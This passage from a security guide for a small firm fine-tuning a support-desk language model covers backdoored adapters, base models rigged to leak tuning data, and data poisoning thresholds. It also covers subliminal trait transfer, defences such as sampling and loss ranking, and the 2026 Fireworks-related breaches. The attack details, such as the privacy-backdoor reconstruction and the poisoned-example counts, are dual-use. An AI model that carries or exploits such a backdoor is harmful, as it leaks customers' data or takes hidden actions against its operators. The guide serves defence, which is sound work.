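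Experiments have found that merging can either preserve a backdoor or weaken it. *LoRA-as-an-Attack* (2024) found that an attacker could merge a backdoored adapter with harmless ones, without further training, and keep both the backdoor and the harmless adapters' skills. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), by Arora, He and colleagues, tested merging as a defence and found that combining a backdoored model with other models cut the attack's success rate by about 75% on average. But a firm that merges adapters for convenience has no way of knowing how much of a backdoor remains. Once someone publishes a merged model as a single file, its users can't easily tell which adapters went into it.

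The support firm can avoid most of this risk by training its own adapter instead of using a stranger's. It already has the examples, and the training costs less than an hour of an employee's time.

### Base models built to leak the tuning data

An attacker can alter a base model before release and, after a developer fine-tunes it on private data, recover information about that data from the fine-tuned model. This can expose the developer's customers even if the model never produces a bad reply.

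The most limited attack reveals whether a text the attacker already has was in the training set. In a version described by Li and colleagues, the attacker first makes the base model memorise the texts of interest. When a developer fine-tunes the model, it partly forgets the texts that are absent from the developer's data but still predicts the others well. The attacker can detect the difference by querying the tuned model. The attack still worked when developers used tuning methods of the same kind as LoRA or quantized the model, although the experiments used fairly small models. Used against a support desk's model, the attack could confirm that a particular person had made a particular complaint.

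Feng and Tramèr, in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), went further and reconstructed individual training examples. Their method uses single units as traps. Consider a unit that calculates w·x + b and passes the result on only if it is positive. If one example x activates it, a simple training step with learning rate η changes its weights to

w′ = w − ηδx and b′ = b − ηδ,

where δ measures how strongly the unit's value affected the loss. Dividing one change by the other gives

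(w′ − w) / (b′ − b) = x.

For example, if x is (3, 1) and ηδ is 0.2, the weights w change by (−0.6, −0.2) and b changes by −0.2. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives (3, 1), the training example itself. The attacker already knows the original w and b from the published model, and needs only the new values. Each planted unit has to stop updating after it captures an example, since later training steps would otherwise overwrite that example. The number of planted units therefore limits how many examples the attacker can steal. In a language model, x is the model's internal representation of some text, which the attacker has to turn back into words.

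The simplest form of the attack requires a copy of the tuned weights, which an attacker could get if the firm published its model or someone broke into the platform. Feng and Tramèr also considered attackers who can only send queries. The typical hosted job uses LoRA, which leaves w and b unchanged, so it is a poor target for this design. Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, also rescales the change to each weight separately, so the division above would no longer return x exactly.

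A 2025 attack is a more realistic threat to the support firm because the attacker needs neither the tuned weights nor control over how the firm trains. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues considered a model maker who, before releasing a base model, trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating questions from its training data that begin with a given word. After a developer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it output questions from the developer's own data.

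The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions in a set of 5,000 examples word for word in a practical setting, and up to 94.9% under more favourable conditions. The researchers also tried to detect such models, but an improved version of the attack evaded their test.

The support firm has 5,000 conversations, and at the lower rate an attacker would recover about 3,800 customer messages, some containing names, order numbers or health complaints. The firm's data differs from the researchers', so this is an illustration of the risk rather than a forecast.

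The attacker must be able to send the instruction and see the reply. A customer-facing chatbot allows both. At the support firm, an attacker can email the instruction to the support desk, but the model's draft goes to an employee, who would see another customer's message in it and should delete the draft. Sending replies automatically would remove that barrier. Training the model on the firm's own computers wouldn't prevent the leak, since it comes from the base model and occurs when someone uses the tuned one. A firm can limit the damage by removing personal details from the examples before training.

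### Laboratory demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers or security companies built every backdoored language model described here. Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). JFrog and others have counted malicious files on Hugging Face, but those files attacked computers through code, so the counts don't measure how many models have backdoors in their weights.

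In a 2023 demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public model hub. Zeng and colleagues note that the edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. The demonstration showed that someone could publish such a model, but not that a criminal had done so.

Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" in Microsoft's account of Lazarus. But he agreed that the research justified preparation.

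The absence of known cases is weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be for most kinds of attack. Banerjee, writing about sabotage in general, points out that nobody hears about the most successful operations and that victims are reluctant to admit to them. The victim of a backdoored model may not even know about the attack. A firm that noticed strange behaviour might still not recognise it as an attack because, according to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), harmless failures in building a model can produce similar symptoms.

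A small developer should therefore guard against stolen keys and malicious files first, because attackers have already used both. Precautions against hidden behaviour take little effort, though. The developer can get its base model directly from an established maker and avoid a stranger's merged or quantized copy, even a popular one. Help Net Security reports that reliable detection of edited neurons requires the original weights for comparison, which is a reason to keep a copy of the maker's release.

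None of this helps if the maker is dishonest or has been compromised without knowing it, but the support firm can still limit what a hidden instruction could do. Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep passwords and production systems out of an agent's reach, record its commands and network connections, and require a person's approval before it takes any consequential action. The firm already has a form of human approval, as long as its staff keep reading the drafts.

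## Preparing training data and keeping poison out of it

A firm can start from a sound base model and still teach it hidden behaviour with its own training file. Data poisoning means placing examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. According to Li and colleagues, research on attacks against fine-tuning most often assumes that the attacker can add training examples but can't change the weights. If the firm trains on text that outsiders wrote, such an attacker can add examples without breaking into anything.

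### Who can add examples to each source

The support firm might take all 5,000 examples from its own support desk or fill gaps with text from elsewhere. The people who could plant poisoned examples differ by source.

| Source | Who could insert examples | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The publisher, anyone whose contributions it accepts, anyone who takes over its account | Questions and answers |
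| Scraped web pages | The site's owner, anyone who can edit or comment, whoever buys the web address after it lapses | The text of the page |
| Paid annotators | Any annotator, and the agency that hires them | The answers, and often the questions |
| Customer conversations and ratings | Any customer | The questions and, through ratings, which replies the firm keeps |
| Text generated by another model | The model's maker, anyone who has altered the model, whoever writes the prompts | The answers, and often the questions |

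Many public datasets combine datasets made by other people. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues point out that Google built its FLAN-PaLM model with more than a thousand open datasets, and that the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions is open to submissions from anyone. A firm that downloads such a collection relies on contributors the publisher may never have met. Pinning the collection to one revision doesn't remove poisoned examples already in it.

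Even more people can alter scraped pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. A scraper copies a page at one moment, so a false edit can enter the training data even if a volunteer reverses it an hour later. Souly and colleagues also note that an attacker could get hired as a contractor to write fine-tuning examples, although they add that few people have studied how practical this would be.

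Customers have less control over the training data than the other outsiders do. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the reply, and the firm's staff wrote the replies. A customer can put a strange phrase into a question but can't dictate the answer. This protection disappears if the firm trains on model-written replies that customers rated highly, because an attacker can then give top ratings to bad replies.

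An attacker can also poison training data when honest staff write the replies. Suppose someone sends 50 complaints that all deserve a refund and contain the same odd phrase. Staff will correctly approve the refunds, and the model may learn to approve a refund whenever it sees the phrase. A reviewer who checks only whether the replies are right will pass every example.

### The 2023 experiments on instruction tuning

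Wan and colleagues tested both wrong and correct labels on models that learn many tasks from written instructions. They trained on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. The total, about 5,000, is roughly what the support firm has. Some tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers chose "James Bond" as the trigger and planted examples in five of the datasets.

The first version of the attack planted negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labeled "positive". With 100 of them in its training data, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, drawn from thirteen datasets it had not trained on. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

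In the second version, all the labels were correct. The researchers picked positive texts that repeated the name and that another model had misclassified as negative. Because little else in these texts explained the label, the model learned to give the name a lot of weight. It misclassified 55.6% of the negative texts after training with 100 such examples, and 77.6% with 400. Wan and colleagues also found that a 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as susceptible to the attack as one with 770 million parameters.

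### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

A hundred examples made up 2% of that training data. If an attacker always needed 2%, a firm could protect itself by collecting more data, and the makers of large base models would be almost safe. Earlier work on base models had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

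Souly and colleagues tested this assumption in a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

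Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of real text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict from the ones before them. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's writing by more than 50.

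With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which, at 20 training tokens per parameter, was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success, rather than their share of the training data. One plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger.

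Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and fairly harmless. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. A simple version of that later training almost removed another backdoor they tested.

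*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports attempts to plant a backdoor in AI agents through the base model's training text. When poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of that text, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the 250-document result doesn't mean that 250 web pages can take over any finished agent.

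### How many poisoned examples a fine-tuning job can take

The support firm can't control the data its base model was trained on, but it does control its own training file. Souly and colleagues ran separate experiments on fine-tuning, including some on Llama 3.1 8B, which is the size the firm chose. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests unless the request was followed by a trigger. Dataset sizes ranged from about 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

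They fitted an equation to the results:

S ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

S is the share of triggered requests on which the attack works, n is the total number of examples, and b is the number of poisoned ones. As b grows, 0.86^b shrinks towards zero, and so does the influence of n. The table shows values calculated from the equation.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 5,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
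|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 13% | 7% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Extra clean data helps a little against 10 poisoned examples and hardly at all against 50. The percentages are rough. The researchers caution that other equations could fit similar data and that small changes to the data could produce a different equation.

The attack also worked when the researchers uploaded poisoned files to OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning interface, training GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the file contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a larger effect than the size of the file. With the smallest file, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of 16.

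Later experiments found very different thresholds, so no single number of poisoned examples marks a safe limit. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), attacks using 100 poisoned examples succeeded at least 99% of the time in some scenarios, while in others the success rate stayed below 8% with twice the share of poisoned data. For *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues ran 161 training jobs with different data mixtures to teach an AI agent to take a harmful extra action. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the file, and became common only from about 1,000.

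A complicated behaviour may need more examples than a simple one, which would explain part of the gap, but the experiments also used different models and settings. The experiments all showed that a large clean dataset is a poor defence. A firm that limits outside material to 1% of its file would admit 50 outside examples in a file of 5,000 and 1,000 in a file of 100,000, so it should limit the number of outside examples instead of the percentage.

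Pallakonda and colleagues also found no warning of the backdoor in the loss curve, one of the few things a customer of a hosted platform can watch. Four jobs with the same mixture of data finished with almost identical losses, yet the backdoor worked 23% of the time in one and 99.7% in another. The jobs differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices during training.

### When another model writes the examples

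A firm with too few examples of a rare complaint can cheaply generate more with a large model. The model that generates the text is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student. The teacher may write something wrong or harmful, which a reader could notice. A less obvious risk is that the student picks up a trait that appears nowhere in the text.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on these numbers became more likely to name the same animal as its favourite. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

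A simplified calculation shows why the shared base would matter when the teacher is itself a fine-tuned model. Suppose the base model has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + v, where v is a small change that gives it the trait. For a given input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jv, where J is a matrix that records how much each weight affects the output. If the student starts at θ and takes a small step to imitate the teacher (by reducing the squared difference between their outputs), its weights change in proportion to

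JᵀJv.

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by v:

vᵀJᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, whatever the input was about. With two weights, let J be (1, 2) and v be (0.1, 0), so only the first weight gives the teacher its trait. Then Jv is 0.1 and the student's step is proportional to (0.1, 0.2). The first weight moves towards the teacher's value, even if the input was a list of numbers. The second weight also moves, although it has nothing to do with the trait. If the student has a different base model, its J is different and its weights play different roles, so the argument no longer applies. The calculation covers only small steps and doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will pick up.

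Experiments suggest that the amount varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with open-weight models and 10,000 lists of numbers at a time. The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the instructions that accompanied each question. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the instructions used in training and 12.9% without them. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

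Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable way of passing on behaviour. That is only partly reassuring for the support firm, because it would use LoRA at rank 16 and the same instructions in training as in daily use, and the effect did appear under those conditions. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently when they tuned models through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public.

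A content filter can't catch such a trait because no single line contains it. Nief and colleagues discarded every line that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, but the student still picked up the preference for wolves. The signal lies in how often the teacher chose one number over another across thousands of lines. Nief and colleagues describe an earlier finding that the effect depends on the few tokens where teacher and student would make different predictions, and that it disappears if training skips them. In real support replies, however, the student also has the most to learn from those tokens.

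If the firm is tuning a Qwen model, it can reduce the risk of subliminal learning by generating examples with a teacher model from another family, since the effect seems to require that the teacher and the tuned model share a base model. The teacher should be the maker's own release, never a stranger's tuned version, and the firm should record the exact version and prompts. Someone still has to read the examples, because any teacher can make up facts, such as the terms of a refund policy.

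### What reading a sample can find

Reading is the only check that needs no software, and the firm can calculate in advance how much it is worth. Suppose 5,000 examples include k poisoned ones and someone reads 200 chosen at random. Each poisoned example has a 4% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of seeing at least one is about

P ≈ 1 − 0.96ᵏ.

If the data contains 50 poisoned examples, the firm has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one in a sample of 200. If it contains 10, the chance is about 34%. Reading the sample at a minute per example takes a little over three hours and costs $100 at the rate used earlier. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 10 poisoned examples, the firm would have to read about 1,300 examples, which takes nearly 22 hours and costs $650.

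These figures hold only if the reader recognises every poisoned example on sight. If the reader recognises only half of them, the chance of catching one falls to 64% with 50 poisoned examples and to 18% with 10. When every reply is correct, as in the refund requests above, the reader may recognise almost none until they have seen the strange phrase several times, and a sample of 200 would contain only two of the 50 on average.

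The experimental results make reading a sample look more useful. A reader would probably miss an attack with 10 poisoned examples, but according to the equation fitted to Llama's results, that attack works only about 13% of the time. An attack that needs 750 examples would put about 30 of them in the sample, giving even an inattentive reader many chances to notice.

Sampling the whole file at random also wastes the reader's time if most of the file is trustworthy. Suppose 4,500 examples come from old conversations that the firm has no reason to doubt and 500 come from a public dataset. If 10 of those 500 are poisoned, someone who reads 200 of the 500 at random has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.6¹⁰), provided they recognise it. This more effective check costs the same $100, but the firm can do it only if it knows where each example came from.

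### Cleaning the file before training

The first job is therefore to record the source of every example. A spreadsheet is enough, with one row per example and columns for an identifier, the source and its version, the date, the person or customer account that supplied the text, and the name of whoever added it to the file. If one example later turns out to be poisoned, the firm can find everything else from the same contributor. None of the experiments described here measured how much a source record helps, so the case for keeping one rests on the arithmetic above.

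The firm should also restrict who can add to the file. New material can stay in a separate folder until a second person approves it. Once the training set is final, the firm can record its hash to detect later changes. The evidence for these steps is indirect. Anthropic writes that attackers find it harder to get material into the training data than to produce enough of it, which suggests that a firm gains most by making access harder.

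Because the number of poisoned examples matters, the firm can limit how many conversations it accepts from each customer. If the limit is five, an attacker needs ten accounts to place 50. A determined attacker could open that many, but the firm may be able to link them by a shared address, payment card or registration date.

Next, the firm removes duplicates. Comparing hashes of each example finds exact copies easily, and ordinary software can find near-copies by measuring how many short runs of words two texts share. This stops an attacker from getting the same message into the training data 50 times. It would not have stopped Souly and colleagues, who made each poisoned document from a different mixture of real and random text, and the studies described in this section did not test it as a defence. Removing duplicates also keeps one frequent complaint from dominating the model's style and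 keeps copies of the test questions out of the training file.

Developers can look for the trigger itself by searching for rare phrases that repeat across examples. A short script can list every run of three to five words that appears in at least five examples and compare the replies in those examples with the rest. If staff approve a refund in 20% of all conversations, about eight of the 40 conversations containing a particular phrase should end in approval. If 38 do, someone should read all 40. Most such phrases will be harmless, such as "arrived broken in the box". A phrase is suspicious if it gives no reason for a refund or comes from a handful of new accounts. The script can't find a trigger that consists of a topic or a language, and it may miss one made of everyday words.

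Wan and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that searching for outliers helps. They trained a model on the poisoned data for two passes, then ranked the examples by the model's loss on each, from highest to lowest. Poisoned examples tended to rank near the top because their labels contradicted the pattern in the rest of the data. Half of the poisoned examples were in the top 6.3% of the file, which the researchers removed. After retraining, the model misjudged 35.2% of the negative texts with the trigger, down from 92.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 3 percentage points.

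In a file of 5,000, that would mean discarding 315 examples to remove 50 poisoned ones. The support firm could read the 315 first, which would take a little over five hours. The method works less well after more training, because the model learns the poisoned examples too. With a model trained for six passes, the researchers would have had to remove 53.2% of the file to catch half the poison. The method also needs the loss for each example, and hosted platforms usually report only an average, so the firm would have to run this step on a rented GPU for a few dollars.

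A firm that can't do any of this can get weaker protection by training for fewer passes or at a lower learning rate. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data instead of ten, the attack's success rate fell from 92.8% to 21.4% and ordinary accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Cutting the learning rate tenfold reduced the attack's success rate to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8 points. The support firm's plan of three passes is close to the safer end, although the attack's success rate rose most between the third and sixth passes.

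Finally, the firm can train two models, one on all its examples and one that leaves out the sources it trusts least. At $7.50 a job, the pair costs $15. *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of tests for methods that detect poisoned models, similarly trained a clean control model for every poisoned mixture. It could be sure the control models were clean because it knew which examples were poisoned. The firm knows only which examples came from people it trusts, so its trusted set may still contain poison.

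The comparison is most useful for deciding whether the firm needs the untrusted data. Staff can judge the two models' replies to the 300 test questions without knowing which model wrote them, as they would when changing platforms. If they prefer the replies from the model trained on trusted examples about half the time or more, the firm can drop the untrusted data without having to prove that it is poisoned.

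If the outside data clearly improves the replies, the firm can use the two models to look for triggers. It adds each suspicious phrase from the earlier search to some ordinary questions and checks whether the replies change more in the second model than in the first. If they do, the firm has a good reason to read every example containing that phrase. If they don't, the data may still contain a trigger that wasn't on the list. Pallakonda and colleagues also showed that the same mixture can produce a weak backdoor in one run and a strong one in the next, so a firm that retrains on the same file has to repeat the comparison with the new model.

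## Uploading data and keys to the platform

The support firm now has to send its clean training file to machines that someone else controls. If intruders reach those machines, what they can take depends largely on what the firm handed over, which includes more than the training file.

| What the firm hands over | What a thief could do with it | Reported after the Fireworks breaches of October 2026 |
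|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Read customers' names, orders and complaints | Intruders reached datasets in some accounts |
| Evaluation data, meaning test questions and the settings of the jobs that score the replies | Read the questions and use any keys in the settings | Intruders read settings that contained keys |
| Keys to other services, such as a second model that marks the replies | Use those services at the firm's expense | Intruders reached stored keys |
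| Permission to read the firm's online storage | Copy everything the permission covers | Uber and Cursor both lost data this way |
| The adapter and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Run the tuned model and probe it for training examples | Intruders reached "incomplete" model weights |
| Account and billing details | Write convincing fake invoices | Intruders reached addresses, invoices and payment history, but not card numbers |
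| Questions and replies once the model is in use | Read them | Fireworks found no effect on its standard serving, but Notion lost chat transcripts |

The firm doesn't have to give the platform access to its storage. Its 5,000 conversations contain about 5 million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of text, so it can upload them as a single file. It must still open an account, and the account details can leak through a company it has never heard of. In November 2025, an intruder at Mixpanel, which analysed website use for OpenAI, took the names, email addresses and rough locations of some of OpenAI's developer customers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*.

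### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the intruder had used them to read environment variables in some customers' evaluation jobs. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and developers often keep keys in them. Fireworks told the affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th. It reported no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the questions sent to models and their replies).

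A month later, on 9 November, Fireworks published further findings from an investigation by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, which it had hired. The intruder had also reached account and billing information. According to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, this included the names and descriptions customers had given their files and models, as well as invoices and account balances. In a limited set of accounts, the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. "Incomplete" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training or partial copies of finished models.

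The first bulletin may have been accurate about what Fireworks knew on 9 October, three days into its investigation. But a customer who took "no evidence" to mean that its training data was safe would have been falsely reassured for 31 days.

By then there had been a second intrusion. On 23 October, someone attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the intruder used that access to run a program on those machines that exposed more customer data, which customers had little reason to expect would be there. Fireworks reported that it detected and stopped the activity the same day. UNN, citing Bloomberg, reports that the intruder reached tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data.

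Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the internal credentials used in the first breach. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* attributes them to an employee, but Fireworks called them "internal", which could also describe credentials that its software used. Cybernews also reports that Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and made it harder to create new credentials without authorisation.

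### What Uber, Notion and Cursor lost

Uber had created a cloud storage area specifically for its supplier's work. On 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, an intruder used the supplier's valid credentials to reach images of driving licences and the text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber learned of the problem on 9 October and immediately cut the data connections. By late November it had notified 149,346 people and had found no misuse of the data, according to Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026).

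Uber's security team oversaw the storage area and had switched on alerts, but none went off. Uber's lawyers told Iowa's attorney general, in a notice that ITPro quotes, that the intruder had used valid credentials, along with data flows that the compromise of the supplier's system had made possible. The alerting software may therefore have failed to distinguish the theft from the supplier's normal activity.

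It's unclear whether Uber had shared the licences for training. A developer could use images paired with their text to train a document-reading model, but such a model also produces such pairs in everyday use. Uber's notice mentions only the supplier's work.

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows managers how their staff use Notion's AI assistant. The data involved was unrelated to training. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which at first appeared to be made-up test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed real customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed that they had accessed chat transcripts. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que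 conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected.

Most of the transcripts didn't identify the writer or the workspace, but they contained whatever the writer had typed. Notion found some of its own access keys in the messages and revoked them on 11 November. It advised affected users to change any password they had given the assistant.

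Notion's contract barred Fireworks from retaining its data. The news aggregator HeadTopics reports in *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク* that Notion later found the endpoint it was using had retained data anyway. Fireworks said its inference services, which don't keep data by default, were unaffected, but it didn't explain how Notion's endpoint related to those services. A customer can't check from outside whether a platform has deleted a question after answering it.

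Cursor's case is the closest to a leak of training data. Cursor used Fireworks for training and inference and had given it a key to a shared storage area, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). The area held traces, step-by-step records of what Cursor's coding agents had done, mostly in 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, which keeps their data out of training. An attacker obtained the key, which Cursor blames Fireworks for exposing, and copied the traces.

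The key gave read-only access to the storage area, but some traces contained access credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to enter other online services that Cursor relied on, and found archived code, support emails and more credentials, including some that customers had sent to the support team. Cursor detected the activity through its monitoring and revoked the Fireworks key, but by then the attacker had a credential for the system that distributes extensions, the add-ons that users install in Cursor's editor.

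On 29 October, the attacker replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that system with an altered version that tried to set up lasting remote access to users' computers. The altered version was available for about 11 hours. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's estimate that at most 5,000 users could have received it, which does not mean that all of their machines were infected. Programming errors and missing administrator rights stopped the remote access from working on most infected machines. Anthropic's own copy of the extension was unaffected.

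Cursor reports that the traces came from fewer than 0.05% of its users and that the exposed credentials belonged to fewer than 0.01% of its customers. The attacker needed only a few working credentials from old training records to reach software that thousands of people install.

Cursor's users could have learned of its connection to Fireworks in advance. Willison (2025) read Cursor's published list of subprocessors (outside companies that handle its data) and noticed that Cursor hosted its custom models on Fireworks. The support firm can read the same kind of list for any platform it is considering.

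### What remains unconfirmed, and what stolen keys cost

David points out that no public statement confirms that just one of the two intrusions explains all three companies' losses. The dates connect Uber's loss to the credentials misused in early October. Notion got its first warning nine days after the second intrusion, which is therefore a plausible but unproven source of its loss. In the accounts above, Cursor hasn't tied the exposure of its key to either date.

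Even less is known about small customers. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and describes the number of affected accounts only as "limited" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). If 1% were affected, that would be about 100 companies. The three companies whose losses have become public are large, with security teams to investigate and lawyers to file notices. A ten-person firm that lost its training file might have told its customers without attracting press coverage, or might not have understood what it had lost.

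Fireworks believes the intruders wanted to sell access to AI models. This is a form of LLMjacking, in which a thief uses a stolen key to run a model or resells the access, and the key's owner gets the bill. Other small developers also faced unauthorized charges that month. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* describes a startup founder who woke up to $449 of charges from Anthropic and OpenAI. After a breach of OpenCode, a coding tool that stores users' keys, individual users reported charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Neither report connects the charges to Fireworks.

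The security company Wiz counted at least 14 developer platforms that reported incidents between October and early November. It found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame a single group. Changing platforms might therefore have moved a customer from one target to another. One of the 14, Zeabur, announced it would close because of its incident, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

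Wiz also followed two keys stolen through one of these platforms. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes of its theft. Heavy use of one key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. Heavy use of the other began after a week, with about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. At list prices, the two keys' use would have cost more than $100,000.

### How one tenant can reach another

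The intruders at Fireworks used the company's own credentials, which gave them access to customers' accounts. On a shared platform, an attacker can also sign up as an ordinary customer and try to break into other customers' data.

TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how two researchers at Wiz, Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik, uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that run customers' models. When the platforms loaded the models, they ran the researchers' code inside containers, where it should have had access only to the researchers' own files. But containers on one machine usually share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core or a careless setting can let a program out. The researchers escaped from their containers and moved through the services' internal systems.

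On all three services, Wiz's researchers could reach other customers' confidential material. Ben-Sasson put the total at "millions of confidential AI artifacts", including models, datasets and code. The companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them. Wiz, which sells cloud security, concluded that containers alone do not separate tenants well enough and urged platforms to isolate customers' workloads more strongly.

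In a separate incident that spring, an intruder may have read secrets that customers had stored in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting demonstrations. The company revoked the exposed access tokens and moved the secrets to a dedicated key-management service, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. It also planned to replace its broad read and write tokens with ones limited to particular tasks.

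Unit 42's 2026 attack across tenants on Vertex AI showed that the problem continued after 2024. Google introduced daily scans after Unit 42's earlier test there. The scans block one route into a container but don't strengthen the container itself.

Separation can also fail without an attacker. On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that Vertex AI had sent some customers' replies to the wrong recipients. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), the fault affected a limited number of replies from certain third-party models when customers used streaming, which delivers a reply piece by piece. Google's Gemini models were not affected, and the company has fixed the fault. A misdirected reply from the support firm's model could reveal a customer's name and order number.

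The firm can ask whether each training job gets its own virtual machine, which has a separate operating system and is harder to escape from than a container. It can also pay for a dedicated deployment. Neither arrangement would protect it from an intruder who holds the platform's administrative credentials.

### What a tuned model can reveal about its training examples

Deleting the training file doesn't remove everything the platform learned from it, because the tuned weights contain traces of the examples. An attacker who already has a text may be able to tell whether the model trained on it, which is called membership inference. One simple method compares the tuned model with its base model:

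D = log P_tuned(y | x) − log P_base(y | x).

Here x is a customer's question and y is the firm's reply. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens and the base model's average loss on them is 2.0. After training, the loss on new replies in the firm's style might fall to 1.5, while the loss on a reply from the training file falls to 1.2. D is then 50 for the new reply and 80 for the one from the file. An attacker who has scored enough unrelated replies to know that D is normally about 50 will suspect that a reply scoring 80 was in the file. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so the attacker will get some cases wrong.

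If the base model is open-weight, the attacker can calculate the second term on their own hardware. Calculating the first requires the tuned weights or an endpoint that returns token probabilities. Someone who stole the adapter from a platform could then calculate both.

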